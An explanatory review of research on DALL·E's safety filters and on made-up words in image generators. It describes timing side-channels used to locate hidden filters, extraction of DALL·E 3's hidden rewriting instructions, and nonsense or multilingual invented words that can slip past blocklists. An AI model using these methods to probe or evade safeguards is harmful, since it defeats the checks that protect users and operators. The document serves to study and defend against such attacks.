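Documents provide stronger evidence than the timings. OpenAI had already described DALL·E 3's image classifier in its October 2023 system card. It had also tested the system on 500 early-user prompts likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image generation component refused another 29.0%, a figure that includes blocks by the image classifier. Microsoft's documentation for DALL·E on its cloud service includes a separate error message for when the safety system has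 filtered a generated image.

Villa and colleagues present their study as uncovering previously unknown filters, but that claim is too strong for the image classifier. Their timings add evidence that one was active in the service they tested and indicate that it ran after the drawing stage, but they cannot show what it looked for. Their diagram of the whole system includes possible components, such as facial recognition, taken from OpenAI's system cards and earlier research as well as from their own tests.

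### How rewriting changed the prompts

DALL·E 3's rewriting could act as a filter without rejecting anything. To measure this, Villa and colleagues took 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 had drawn and ran both the original and the rewritten text through the Moderation API. They treated the API's 11 scores as the coordinates of a point and compared its distance from zero before and after:

toxicity change = (length after − length before) / length before × 100%

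With only two categories, a prompt that scored 0.6 and 0.8 would have a score vector of length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. If the rewritten text scored 0.06 and 0.08, the length would fall to 0.1, a change of −90%.

The mean change was −64% and the median −84%. The gap suggests that the rewriting softened most prompts heavily but softened a few only slightly or made them worse. A few increases can shift the mean a lot, because a score cannot fall by more than 100% but can rise by any amount.

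In one example, a blunt description of a starving, injured child became a longer one that called for empathy but kept the injuries. Its toxicity fell by 98%. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores was 0.74, so the mix of harms stayed broadly similar.

Part of the decrease may come from the measurement. The rewritten prompts were much longer, and a classifier may give the same content a lower score when a description of the scene surrounds it. A comparison with prompts that were lengthened but not softened would have separated the two effects. The sample also leaves out every prompt that DALL·E 3 rejected. On the other hand, some prompts included a request not to add detail, which may have limited the rewriting. The scores describe only the text, and the pictures may have changed less.

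Users could see some of this rewriting, but not the instructions behind it. On July 29, 2024, the researchers got the language model to reproduce those instructions, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Both versions required the model to translate prompts into English, avoid the style of artists whose latest work was made after 1912, and avoid copyrighted characters.

The API's instructions told the model to give each person a descent and a gender, with every descent equally likely, while ChatGPT's contained no such rule. The API's version prohibited images of politicians and other public figures, but ChatGPT's told the model to substitute somebody of similar gender and physique who did not look like the person. ChatGPT's version also told the model to replace a modern artist's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium.

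A language model can invent plausible instructions or omit real ones. The API's answers were inconsistent, so Villa and colleagues asked several times and compared the results. They also suggest checking whether the model's behavior matches the rules, for example when a prompt names a public figure. The Decoder, a technology news site, published its own copy of ChatGPT's instructions for DALL·E 3. It matches the researchers' version on translation into English and on the three permitted image sizes, so the model is unlikely to have invented the instructions entirely.

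The missing rule about diversity is harder to explain. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that rewritten prompts would describe a wider range of people. The company may have dropped the rule or moved it elsewhere by July 2024, or the model may have left it out of its answer. Neither version contains an instruction to soften violent or vulgar language, so the softening may have been a by-product of the language model's general training. Villa and colleagues call it an "implicit" filter.

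### Closing the leaks

Villa and colleagues reported the ChatGPT leak to OpenAI on October 19, 2024, and the company acknowledged it three days later. They propose six countermeasures, most of which would reduce what outsiders can learn.

To prevent the timing leak, the researchers suggest that the service pick a time at random from the distribution of successful response times and hold the error message until then. If successful images took between 10 and 18 seconds, a blocklist rejection that was ready after 0.1 seconds might reach the user after 13 seconds. Just adding a random delay to each rejection would not be enough, because anyone could repeat a request and look at the shortest response time, which would still be longer for a late filter than for an early one.

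Delaying error messages to match the timing of successful responses requires a good model of the successful times. The researchers fitted a log-normal curve to DALL·E 2's times and gamma curves to DALL·E 3's, and a standard test found no significant mismatch. They did not try the method on a working service. Because the method can only delay responses, an error message will be late if an image classifier blocks a picture after 14 seconds and the service has picked a response time of 11. A patient tester might still detect the excess of slow rejections. People whose harmless prompts were blocked would also wait as long for an error as for a picture.

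Another proposal is a rejection cache, which would store a rejected prompt for a limited time and block any repeat immediately. This would prevent testers from averaging out noise with repeated requests. It would also prolong mistakes. When DALL·E 3 rejected a harmless prompt, the user could sometimes succeed by trying again, but a cache would keep blocking the prompt until the entry expired.

The researchers also propose that OpenAI stop sending internal messages to the browser, use the same filters in all its image models, and hide rewritten prompts. Users could then no longer compare the two models or read how the language model had changed their request. The service would delete the rewritten prompt from the conversation after drawing the image, so that nobody could get the language model to reveal it. These measures would hinder auditors as much as attackers, which is part of the wider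 dispute over secret filters. The remaining proposal is to improve the filters' coverage of languages other than English.

### Retirement and successors

Nobody can now repeat these experiments on the original models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the retirement of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on November 14, 2025 and removed them from its API on May 12, 2026, nine months after the study appeared. OpenAI later retired ChatGPT's separate DALL·E option too. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* gives the deadline for downloading old pictures from it.

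The study's data remain public, with scrambled codes in place of the harmful prompts. Other researchers can reanalyse the response times, and perhaps resolve the discrepancy over the number of requests, but they cannot collect new response times. The *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes a small replication with five word pairs and 50 requests, but it depends on access to DALL·E 2. The comparison with the Moderation API has a similar problem, because OpenAI shut down its older text-moderation models in October 2025.

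For its newer image models, OpenAI discloses some of the information that the researchers had to infer. According to its current guide for programmers, the error for a blocked request may include the stage at which a filter blocked it ("input" or "output") and broad categories such as violence or harassment, but not the classifiers' internal labels or scores. The language model still rewrites prompts, and OpenAI returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", the opposite of what Villa and colleagues recommended.

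The stage label shows the stage at which an individual request was blocked, which the 4.8-second boundary was meant to show, but it doesn't identify the component responsible. An "input" block could come from a blocklist, a classifier or a language model, and response times might still help distinguish them. Customers can also request up to three partial images during generation. A request that returns one and then fails must have reached the generator.

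Users have begun to apply these clues. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes asking the model gpt-image-2 for pictures of a television exercise programme. The request failed with an error that gave the stage as "output" and the category as sexual. ChatGPT generated images from the same prompt without an error, and other users in the thread report similar differences. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. ChatGPT may have a more lenient filter, but it may also have rewritten the prompt or happened to generate a more modest picture.

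Any careful study of gpt-image-2 would have to be quick, because OpenAI will shut the model down on February 10, 2027, less than ten months after the date of its April 2026 version. Villa and colleagues took about a year to publish their results after extracting DALL·E 3's instructions.

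## The claim that DALL·E 2 had a hidden vocabulary

DALL·E 2 could draw people convincingly, but when a user asked for a picture with writing in it, the letters usually formed no known word. Daras and Dimakis (2022), two researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that this gibberish was not random. They typed some of it back in as a prompt and got consistent pictures, including birds from the string "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

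A Twitter thread about the claim went viral in May 2022. Daras and Dimakis pointed out that a string whose meaning nobody knows could pass a safety filter's blocklist, which contains only words that its makers thought of. How much this mattered depended on whether the strings really had meanings.

### From gibberish to prompt

Like Villa and colleagues later, Daras and Dimakis had only black-box access to DALL·E 2. They chose a subject, such as vegetables, and asked for a picture containing writing about it. The prompt might describe a book with the word written on it, or two people discussing the subject "with subtitles". They then read the lettering by eye, typed it in as a new prompt, and checked whether the resulting pictures shared a subject.

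The researchers asked DALL·E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables and transcribed two strings of text from the result. When used as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. The researchers suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their crops. When they repeated the experiment, they got a four-word string beginning with "Contarra". About half of the images it produced showed insects or other pests, and most of the rest showed other animals. A picture of two whales talking about food contained lettering that they read as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced seafood when used as a prompt.

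The researchers then used the strings as if they were words. They asked for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" in several styles, and the pictures still showed something that flies, though sometimes an insect instead of a bird. They also joined the bird string to the insect string with the English word "eating". Only some of the images showed birds eating insects.

Daras and Dimakis called their study "very preliminary". Some of the text they transcribed produced unrelated images. Finding robust strings took "a lot of experimentation", which involved varying the requests, selecting parts of the text and testing them for consistency. They did not report how many strings they tried or how many images they generated for each. The news summary *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* noted that the paper had "only a handful of quantitative results".

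Even the transcription left room for choice. Daras's website summarizes his work with Dimakis and gives the whale text as "Wa ch zod rea", one word shorter than in the paper. The two versions are different prompts, and a researcher who can try several readings of blurred letters has several chances to find one that works. The website also refers to "the DALLE-2 language". In the abstract they presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Daras and Dimakis wrote more cautiously that DALL·E 2 "seems to have" a hidden vocabulary.

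### Hilton's objection

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied on Twitter that DALL·E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. According to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, Hilton found that adding "3D render" to the gibberish phrase said to mean insects produced undersea creatures and rocks. If the phrase did mean insects, the results should have been 3D renders of insects. Hilton's best guess was that the matches were "random chance", though Hilton acknowledged that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the two-part scientific name of a bird or an insect.

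Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that some of their strings were more reliable than others. They considered "Apoploe vesrreaitais" much more robust than the insect string, but did not say how many times it worked. Vice reported that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" always generated birds. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* reports birds and other flying creatures in most attempts, but does not say how many were made.

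Hilton's remark about scientific names suggests a possible cause. Millière (2022) noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that the string shares its initial tokens with "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae", the scientific names of two bird families. Fragments of bird names may therefore be partly responsible.

The strings are hard to judge without counts, and even a count from ten images would leave much uncertainty. If 4 of the ten matched a string's supposed meaning, the 95% confidence interval for its true match rate would run from about 12% to 74%. That interval assumes the string wasn't chosen because it did well, but Daras and Dimakis had searched for strings that worked, so how surprising a match is depends partly on how many they tried.

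### How many matches luck can produce

Suppose that a string has no effect at all, and that a given concept, such as insects, appears in 5% of images by chance. The probability of 4 or more hits in 10 images is 1 minus the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 hits:

1 − 0.59874 − 0.31512 − 0.07463 − 0.01048 = 0.00103

For a string and a concept chosen in advance, this would be good evidence of a real effect, since luck would produce such a result only about once in a thousand trials. But now suppose that a researcher tries 100 strings and would accept a match with any of 20 concepts. That makes 2,000 comparisons, and the expected number of lucky matches is

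100 × 20 × 0.00103 ≈ 2.06

The researcher would have about two words for a dictionary even though no string meant anything. The numbers of strings and concepts are illustrative, because Daras and Dimakis did not report theirs. But their procedure allowed many comparisons, since they did not commit to a meaning before they saw the pictures.

The calculation also depends heavily on the 5%. If a concept appeared in 20% of images, the probability of 4 or more hits in 10 would be about 0.12, so 100 meaningless strings would produce about 12 matches for that concept alone. Some subjects probably are this common when a generator does not recognise a word. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) gave Midjourney 130 prompts it was unlikely to recognise, including invented names and corrupted words. They identified ten "default images"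 that recurred for unrelated prompts, including a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head. Birds were common in the images generally.

Midjourney may not behave like DALL·E 2, and Simonen and colleagues used one fixed seed for their main experiment, which makes images more alike. Their results still show why a tester has to measure how often each concept appears by chance. Daras and Dimakis reported that when the insect string did not produce insects, it mostly produced other animals. If DALL·E 2 also tended to produce animals by default, an animal match would be weaker evidence of a hidden vocabulary than a match with airplanes.

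Luck would be a poor explanation for a string that produced birds every time. If each image had a 5% chance of showing birds, the probability of getting birds in 10 out of 10 images would be about one in 10 trillion. At 20%, it would be about one in 10 million, so even 2,000 comparisons would hardly ever produce such a result. If Vice's description of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is roughly right, Hilton's guess of random chance is plausible for some weaker strings but not for that one.

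### What a vocabulary would require

The claim that DALL·E 2 had a hidden vocabulary contains four claims: that some strings have a consistent effect on the images, that they have meanings that hold in new contexts, that they combine as words do in a language, and that they can be found in the text the model produces in its images. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

The evidence of a consistent effect is strongest for "Apoploe vesrreaitais", although Daras and Dimakis did not measure how often it worked. The evidence is weaker for the insect string, and they published only examples for "Vicootes" and the whale text. Some consistency is expected from any string, because its embedding is the same every time. In a Twitter thread, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) argued that random strings can point to consistent regions of the embedding space. Daras and Dimakis conjectured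 that CLIP's text encoder places "Apoploe vesrreaitais" close to "bird". Under either explanation, a string can reliably produce the same kind of image without belonging to a system of words.

It is less clear whether the strings keep their meanings in new contexts. The insect string failed Hilton's test with "3D render". The bird string did better, but only because Daras and Dimakis described its meaning as "something that flies" when some of the pictures showed insects. Widening a category after seeing the results lets researchers count failures as successes.

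Keeping the same subject across styles is also weaker evidence than it seems. Simonen and colleagues gave Midjourney the Finnish word "kinkku" (ham) and got default images. When they added "in the style of cubism" or "oil on canvas", the style changed but the motif remained. A default image can therefore keep its subject across styles without representing the word's meaning. A more demanding test would put a made-up word into scenes where its supposed subject is unusual, such as a bird in an office, and compare the results with those for the ordinary English word.

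Daras and Dimakis offered one main example to support the claim that the strings combine like language, a prompt that joined the bird and insect strings with the English word "eating" and produced birds eating insects. The English word supplied the grammar. Birds often eat insects, so a request for a bird eating something might produce an insect whatever the rest of the prompt contained. The paper doesn't report replacing the insect string with other gibberish, which would have tested this. It also doesn't report reversing the two strings, which would have been a useful check because "birds eating bugs" and "bugs eating birds" mean different things in a language.

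DALL·E 2 might have failed the reversed test even in plain English. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022) reports a study in which people judged DALL·E 2's pictures for 75 English prompts about relations such as touching. On average, 22.2% of participants agreed that a picture matched its prompt, and no relation averaged significantly more than 40%. A failure on the reversed test would therefore not prove that the made-up words were meaningless. But because DALL·E 2 handled relations so poorly, a successful picture may only reflect which things usually appear together in photographs, so the example is poor evidence of grammar.

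The claim that the text in DALL·E 2's images reveals its vocabulary has the least support. Bach accepted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds but called the connection with that text spurious, because DALL·E 2 wrote different "secret words" every time. If it had a stable word for vegetables, repeated requests should have produced that word each time. Millière observed that most of the transcribed gibberish did not reliably produce any particular subject, and warned that the phrase "hidden vocabulary" may be misleading.

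A made-up word can also produce consistent images without coming from one of DALL·E 2's pictures. Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* describes an experiment in which Rapha Gontijo Lopes, a research scientist at Google Brain, combined parts of two scientific names for groups of fish into a nonsense prompt that consistently produced images of fish.

The farmer and whale examples also depend on a loose standard for a match. "Vicootes" counted as a match because it produced images of the subject requested. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced something else, but was also accepted because farmers might talk about birds. Tractors, rain or soil would have fitted just as well. Rachael Tatman, a language technology educator whom Daras and Dimakis thank for feedback, said the paper helped show how easily people see things in a "language-y" way.

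There could still be a weaker link between the lettering and its subject. Bach thought that DALL·E 2's strings somewhat resembled what the user had asked for. A garbled spelling of "airplane" might keep enough of the word to produce airplanes. Daras and Dimakis reported that gibberish from a request for that word frequently did so, but they gave neither the strings nor a count. They also checked their strings for misspellings of normal words in various languages and found none, so this may not explain their best examples.

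### A test without the selection problem

The simplest fix would have been to separate the search from the test. Researchers could try as many strings as they liked, write down a meaning for each promising one, and then generate new images to test that meaning. In the worked example, about two strings pass the search by luck. If each gets ten new images, the probability that either scores 4 or more again is about 0.002.

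But ten new images would be too few to test the weaker strings fairly. A string that produced its subject 40% of the time would score at least 4 out of 10 in only about 62% of such tests. With 30 images and a pass mark of 6, it would pass more than 99% of the time. A string with no effect, whose subject appeared by chance in 5% of images, would pass about 0.3% of the time.

Researchers who could not generate more images could instead require more hits for a match, to account for the number of comparisons they made. With 2,000 comparisons and a chance rate of 5%, they would need to require at least 6 hits in 10 to keep the probability of any lucky match below 5%. To count the comparisons, they must have recorded every string and concept they tried, including the failures.

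The test would also need random strings of similar length as controls, to show how often each concept appears by chance, and ordinary words, to show how consistently a real word produces images of what it names. Judges would choose each image's subject from a fixed list without knowing which string had produced the image, so that nobody could later widen "bird" to "something that flies".

Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used many of these safeguards to study invented words in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser generated 16 images from each of 354 strings, including 150 random controls, using the same seeds for every string. A program scored how closely the images from each string resembled one another, and Fraser checked the strings with perfect scores for existing meanings. One of the 50 unpronounceable controls also got a perfect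 score, which Fraser considered the kind of chance result to be expected among that many strings.

That design can show whether strings have consistent effects, but not whether the lettering in a model's pictures reveals such strings. To test that, researchers would have to transcribe the lettering from many pictures about vegetables and many about other subjects, then use each transcription as a prompt. If the lettering carried information about a picture's subject, the strings from the vegetable pictures would produce vegetables more often than the other strings would. Researchers can no longer run this test on DALL·E 2 because OpenAI has retired it.

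## Experiments on why made-up words produce consistent images

A made-up word may produce consistent pictures because it contains pieces of real words, or because it looks like a certain type of word, such as the Latin name of a species. Its embedding may also happen to be close to that of a real subject. CLIP can also match a string of letters with a picture of those letters, so some strings may consistently produce lettering. More than one explanation can be true of the same word, but they lead to different predictions. Someone who knows the languages those pieces come from should be able to guess the subject from the spelling if the pieces are responsible, but not if the embeddings are close by accident.

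### Words assembled from several languages

Daras and Dimakis took strings from DALL·E 2's pictures and then looked for their meanings. Millière instead started with a subject and built a word for it from pieces of its names in German, Italian, French and Spanish. For example, DALL·E 2 drew butterflies when given "farpapmaripterling", which contains parts of "Schmetterling", "farfalla", "papillon" and "mariposa". Millière reports similar results for birds, lizards, rabbits, cliffs and planes, and even for an abstract subject, exasperation. Because Millière chose each meaning before seeing the pictures, the matches were much less likely to be luck.

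Made-up words probably produce consistent images because the training data is multilingual. Captions from the internet come in many languages, so a generator can learn to associate "papillon" with pictures of butterflies even if its developers didn't intend to teach it French. A made-up word that combines pieces of several words for the same thing could then produce images of that thing.

The pieces did not have to match CLIP's tokens. When Millière cut the words for "bird" at arbitrary points and combined the pieces, the new words still produced images of birds. Either enough of the original tokens survived, or the text encoder could recognise parts of words that the tokenizer had divided in an unfamiliar way.

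Millière also put the made-up words into English sentences, including one about a butterfly landing on a firefighter, and reports "some success". The grammar was English, as in Daras and Dimakis's example.

The study doesn't report success rates or how many words failed on DALL·E 2. It shows a few sample images for each word, and Millière calls the evidence preliminary. For one of the bird words, the study shows four images. Even if all four show birds, the 95% confidence interval for the word's true success rate runs from about 40% to 100%.

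*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) provides better-controlled evidence that DALL·E 2 responded to parts of words. Rassin and colleagues generated 12 images for each prompt and compared the results with those from a slightly different control prompt. A basket appeared in all 12 images of a basketball near groceries, but in only five of the images of a football near groceries. Across six such pairs, the property they were looking for spread to the second object in 97.2% of images, compared with 15.2% for the controls. However, "basketball" is common enough that it may be a single token, in which case the basket came from associations with the whole word and not from a separate fragment.

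### Failures on a second model

Millière tried some of the words on DALL·E mini, an open model that, despite its name, differs from DALL·E 2 in design, training data and tokenizer. The butterfly word "farpapmaripterling" produced mushrooms. A second butterfly word, "maripofarterling", which uses pieces of the German, Italian and Spanish names but not the French one, produced butterflies on both models. A bird word and a lizard word that had worked on DALL·E 2 both produced houses on DALL·E mini.

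Millière suggests that the houses might count as a success of another kind, because the two words look French and so did the houses. That is possible, but like widening "bird" to "something that flies", it makes the explanation hard to prove wrong, since either a lizard or a French house would count as a success.

The made-up words that worked on DALL·E mini seemed to work on DALL·E 2 as well, but not the other way round. Millière therefore suspects that larger models trained on more data respond more strongly to such words. Similarly, Rassin and colleagues noticed that DALL·E 2 often drew both meanings of an ambiguous English word in one picture, while DALL·E mini drew only the common one. But the two models differ in so many ways that neither comparison can isolate the effect of size. The transfer failures do show that a made-up word's meaning can depend on the model, so a list compiled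 for one generator would be unreliable for another.

Made-up words could get past a blocklist, as Daras and Dimakis had warned about their own strings. As a defence, Millière considers rejecting any prompt that contains a word missing from a large multilingual dictionary, but this would also block prompts with names or typing errors. A classifier that checks the finished image avoids the problem because it can recognise a butterfly whatever word produced the picture.

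### Words that only look Latin or medical

Other made-up words in the study don't contain a meaningful part of any specific word. Made-up two-part Latin species names produced images of living things, and Millière found that invented drug names such as "vacyloraxin" also had consistent associations. The invented place name "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes like a German or Austrian village. "Beaussoncour" produced an old French town on DALL·E 2, but something like 17th-century French portraits on DALL·E mini.

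This kind of resemblance seems to determine little more than a broad category. To get a particular sort of animal, Millière had to include English words, as in "flyosus wingensis", which produced flying insects but whose meaning most people could guess. The two explanations may also work together. In "Apoploe vesrreaitais", the resemblance to a species name could explain why the images show an animal, and the fragments of bird names could explain why that animal is a bird.

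A larger experiment tested whether the letters of a word can influence a picture even without a familiar prefix or ending. When people have to match the names "kiki" and "bouba" to a spiky shape and a round one, the great majority call the spiky one "kiki". Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, looked for the same pattern in Stable Diffusion. They built 324 words from letters that people associate with sharpness, such as "kitaki", and 324 from letters associated with roundness, such as "bodubo". For each word they generated 50 images of an object with that "shape".

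They then used CLIP to score how sharp or round the images were by comparing them with adjectives such as "spiky" and "plump". In random pairs of one sharp-sounding and one round-sounding word, the sharp-sounding word had the higher sharpness score about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler test also found more corners in images from the sharp-sounding words, with an average of 12.75 compared with 11.47 for the round-sounding words.

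The model probably did not learn this from articles about the experiment. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion LAION captions and found only 12 that mentioned both "kiki" and "bouba" in the relevant sense. Some of the made-up words also resembled real words, as "donudo" does "doughnut", and could produce images of similar objects.

The effect is real on average but too small to help much with a single word. When 75 people tried to match pairs of these images with the words used to generate them, 55% of their answers were correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A different group of 100 people did better with "kiki" and "bouba" themselves, getting 73% right.

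Tests on other models and with other methods gave mixed results. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) reports no effect in BLIP2 and ViLT, two models that connect images with text, while the results for CLIP and GPT-4o depended on the test. In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) showed two versions of CLIP pairs of drawings that differed only in whether their outlines were curved or jagged. A model got credit only if it chose a suitable word for both drawings. The models succeeded roughly 80% of the time with English adjectives, but did not consistently beat chance with made-up words.

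These results do not necessarily conflict. A slight tendency can show up across 648 words and thousands of images but be too weak to decide individual pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to reproduce the 2023 result with Japanese models. The letter "p" counts as sharp in the English experiment, but it is common in Japanese words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby). This suggests that the English models had learned patterns in English vocabulary rather than a universal link between sound and shape. Such patterns would be enough to explain the effect of made-up words, since a word built like the words for spiky things could produce slightly spikier pictures.

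### Fraser's test of English sound clusters

English words that share a sound sometimes share a meaning, as "glow", "gleam" and "glitter" do. Fraser tested whether such clusters make an invented word's images more consistent in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser combined ten openings, ten middles and eight endings into 200 words, such as "snudgeoid", and compared them with the random controls and four familiar strings, "goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "crungus". "Crungus" is a nonsense word that attracted attention online in 2022 because several generators drew the same sort of creature for it.

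Fraser measured consistency with a score called Purity@1. CLIP converts the study's 5,664 images into embeddings, and a program finds each image's nearest neighbour, the most similar other image. A word's score is the share of its 16 images whose nearest neighbour came from the same word, so six out of 16 gives a score of 0.375. A generator that drew the same default portrait for many unknown words would score badly, because a portrait's nearest neighbour could come from any of those words.

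| Strings | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Random but pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Random consonants | 50 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Familiar strings | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 |

The words from sound clusters thus had about six matching images out of 16 on average, and the pronounceable controls had about three. Cohen's d expresses such a gap relative to the spread of scores within the groups, which was about 0.294:

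d = (0.371 − 0.209) / 0.294 = 0.55

By convention, this is a medium effect. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen sound-cluster word would score higher than a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001), but many controls still scored higher than many of the sound-cluster words.

The sound clusters may not explain the gap, because the two pronounceable groups differed in at least two other ways, although Fraser considers the clusters the only systematic difference. The constructed words had five to nine letters and the controls three to five, so the constructed words gave the text encoder more input. Many constructed words may also have contained a complete English word. About a quarter of the hundred possible combinations of an opening and a middle are English words, including "skunk", "sloth", "broom"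 and "crash". Fraser removed finished words that were in the dictionary, but an English word with an added ending could remain.

A fairer experiment would have matched the controls to the constructed words in length and number of tokens, and used constructed words that contained no whole English words. Without those precautions, the result supports the word-piece explanation at least as well as the sound-based one.

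The study's most striking examples have the same problem. Seven constructed words got a perfect score. Fraser excluded four, including "crashor" and "groomus" for containing "crash" and "groom", but kept "crashax" and "broomix", which contain "crash" and "broom". Applying the rule consistently would leave only "snudgeoid", which produced robots and has the same ending as "android". That would be one perfect score among 200 words, which is no better than the one among the 50 consonant strings.

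Fraser also explained individual pictures after seeing them. "Broomix" produced a character in the style of French and Belgian comics, and Fraser calls "-ix", as in "Asterix", arguably the strongest cluster in the data, although words with that ending had the lowest average score of the eight endings (0.295, compared with a high of 0.452 for "-ling").

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model Fraser tested, dates from 2022, and Fraser lists SDXL, Flux, DALL·E 3 and generators with other text encoders as untested. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also processes prompts with the text encoder of the same CLIP model that Fraser used to score the images. The score therefore measures similarity as CLIP represents it, and Fraser acknowledges that people might not agree that a word's pictures show the same thing.

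### Accidental closeness and deliberate closeness

Fraser's controls are evidence for another explanation. If images from the same random string had nothing in common, an image's nearest neighbour would come from the same string only about 15 times in 5,663, or 0.3% of the time. The pronounceable controls averaged 20.9% and the consonant strings 14.1%. Shared starting noise cannot explain this, because every string used the same 16 seeds, which should, if anything, make an image resemble those that other strings produced from the same seed.

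Some random strings produce distinctive, recurring pictures, which fits Bach's argument. Most do so weakly or not at all, and at least half of the consonant strings scored zero. A randomly generated string may also happen to be a real word or name that the model has learned. The two pronounceable controls with perfect scores were "gopis", the milkmaids in stories about the Hindu god Krishna, and "coxen", as in Coxen's fig parrot, an Australian bird.

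Researchers have controlled closeness in embedding space directly and shown that it can determine what Stable Diffusion draws. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 pairs of common nouns and generated ten images from a point between the embeddings of each pair. When the point was exactly halfway, at least two of the ten images showed both things for 62.1% of the pairs. When it was nine tenths of the way towards one noun, the figure fell to between 14% and 26%, depending on which noun was closer.

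Matsuhira and colleagues wanted to generate pictures that people would find natural for a word that does not exist, which could help with inventing brand names. They assume that people associate such a word with real words that sound like it. They replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder with one trained to place a made-up word between the real words that sound most like it, so "broin" falls between "brain" and "bone". They tested 242 made-up words. With an earlier version of the method, the subject of the nearest real word appeared in at least two of ten images for 93.0% of the made-up words, and the subjects of the two nearest words appeared together for 66.9%.

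The program that detected these subjects relied on CLIP and sometimes gave false positives on abstract pictures. A more basic limit is that Matsuhira and colleagues built similarity in sound into their encoder. Their results show that a made-up word will produce a blend if its embedding lies between those of two real words, but not that CLIP's own encoder puts it there.

An optimisation program can also search directly for text whose embedding is close to a picture's, by trying many combinations of tokens and keeping the closest ones. The result is usually a sequence that no person would write or understand. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compared several such programs on images generated from 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion.

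The optimised sequences were closer to the pictures in CLIP's embedding space than the original prompts were, but they were not better prompts. Williams and colleagues used them to generate new images and measured how far these were from the images that the original prompts produced, with lower scores being better. The original prompts scored 210 when run again, and ordinary captions from an automatic captioning program scored 270. The best of the programs not designed to produce readable text scored 280, although it matched the captions on a second measure. A string can therefore be very close to a picture in CLIP's embedding space and still be a mediocre prompt for the generator, so closeness alone does not fully explain why made-up words produce consistent images.

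The unreadable sequences weren't entirely meaningless either. For a picture of a friendly goblin covered in branches, the programs produced strings that contained "smiling", "trees" and "orc". Much of the strings' effect may come from ordinary words and pieces of words, an explanation that Millière's butterfly examples also support. The programs also needed many rounds of search, because a random string will be close to some subject but rarely to one chosen beforehand.

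### Strings that CLIP can read

CLIP learned from photographs full of shop signs, labels and captions, and it can read text in images to some extent. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested how far this ability depends on knowing the word. They made 20,000 strings of random letters, drew each one as black text on a plain background, and had CLIP pick the right string for each picture out of all 20,000. It succeeded for 61.77% of the pictures, and for 79.19% of the strings when it had to pick the right picture for each string instead. For real words, the two rates were 76.38% and 91.46%.

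Most of these strings almost certainly never appeared in CLIP's training data, so CLIP must represent their spelling, at least roughly. Materzyńska and colleagues also separated spelling from the rest of the embedding by training two filters, one that kept mainly spelling and one that removed it. With the second filter, a generator still drew what a word referred to but added less lettering to the image.

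This means CLIP can make images consistent without linking a nonsense string to any subject, because the picture that best matches the string may be a picture of the string itself. When Materzyńska and colleagues used CLIP to steer an image generator, nonsense prompts were more likely than real words to produce images containing text, perhaps because they had no other visual meaning.

Letter matching can explain why a made-up word produces lettering, but not why "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces birds. If CLIP only matched letters with letters, that prompt would produce a sign that read "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Letter matching may still affect measurements like Fraser's. If a string made Stable Diffusion draw similar lettering every time, CLIP would rate the images as similar and the string would get a high score, even though it had no meaning beyond its spelling.

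### Whether the effect survives in newer generators

Most of these experiments used generators that encode prompts with CLIP alone. Newer generators often add a language model or replace CLIP with one, and some evidence suggests that letter patterns still matter in them. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also tested DeepFloyd-IF, a 2023 generator that encodes prompts with the language model T5. In random pairs of words, the sharp-sounding word had the higher sharpness score 63% of the time, compared with 74% for Stable Diffusion. The comparison is uneven because they generated only one image per word for DeepFloyd-IF, which adds noise and pulls the percentage toward 50%.

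Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, studied more recent models: Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which combine CLIP with T5, and a version of FLUX.2 that uses the language model Qwen3. They replaced each token's embedding with its average over unrelated sentences. This kept the token's usual meaning but removed information about the rest of the prompt. In most tests, an automated judge rated the resulting images at least as good as normal ones for more than 40% of prompts.

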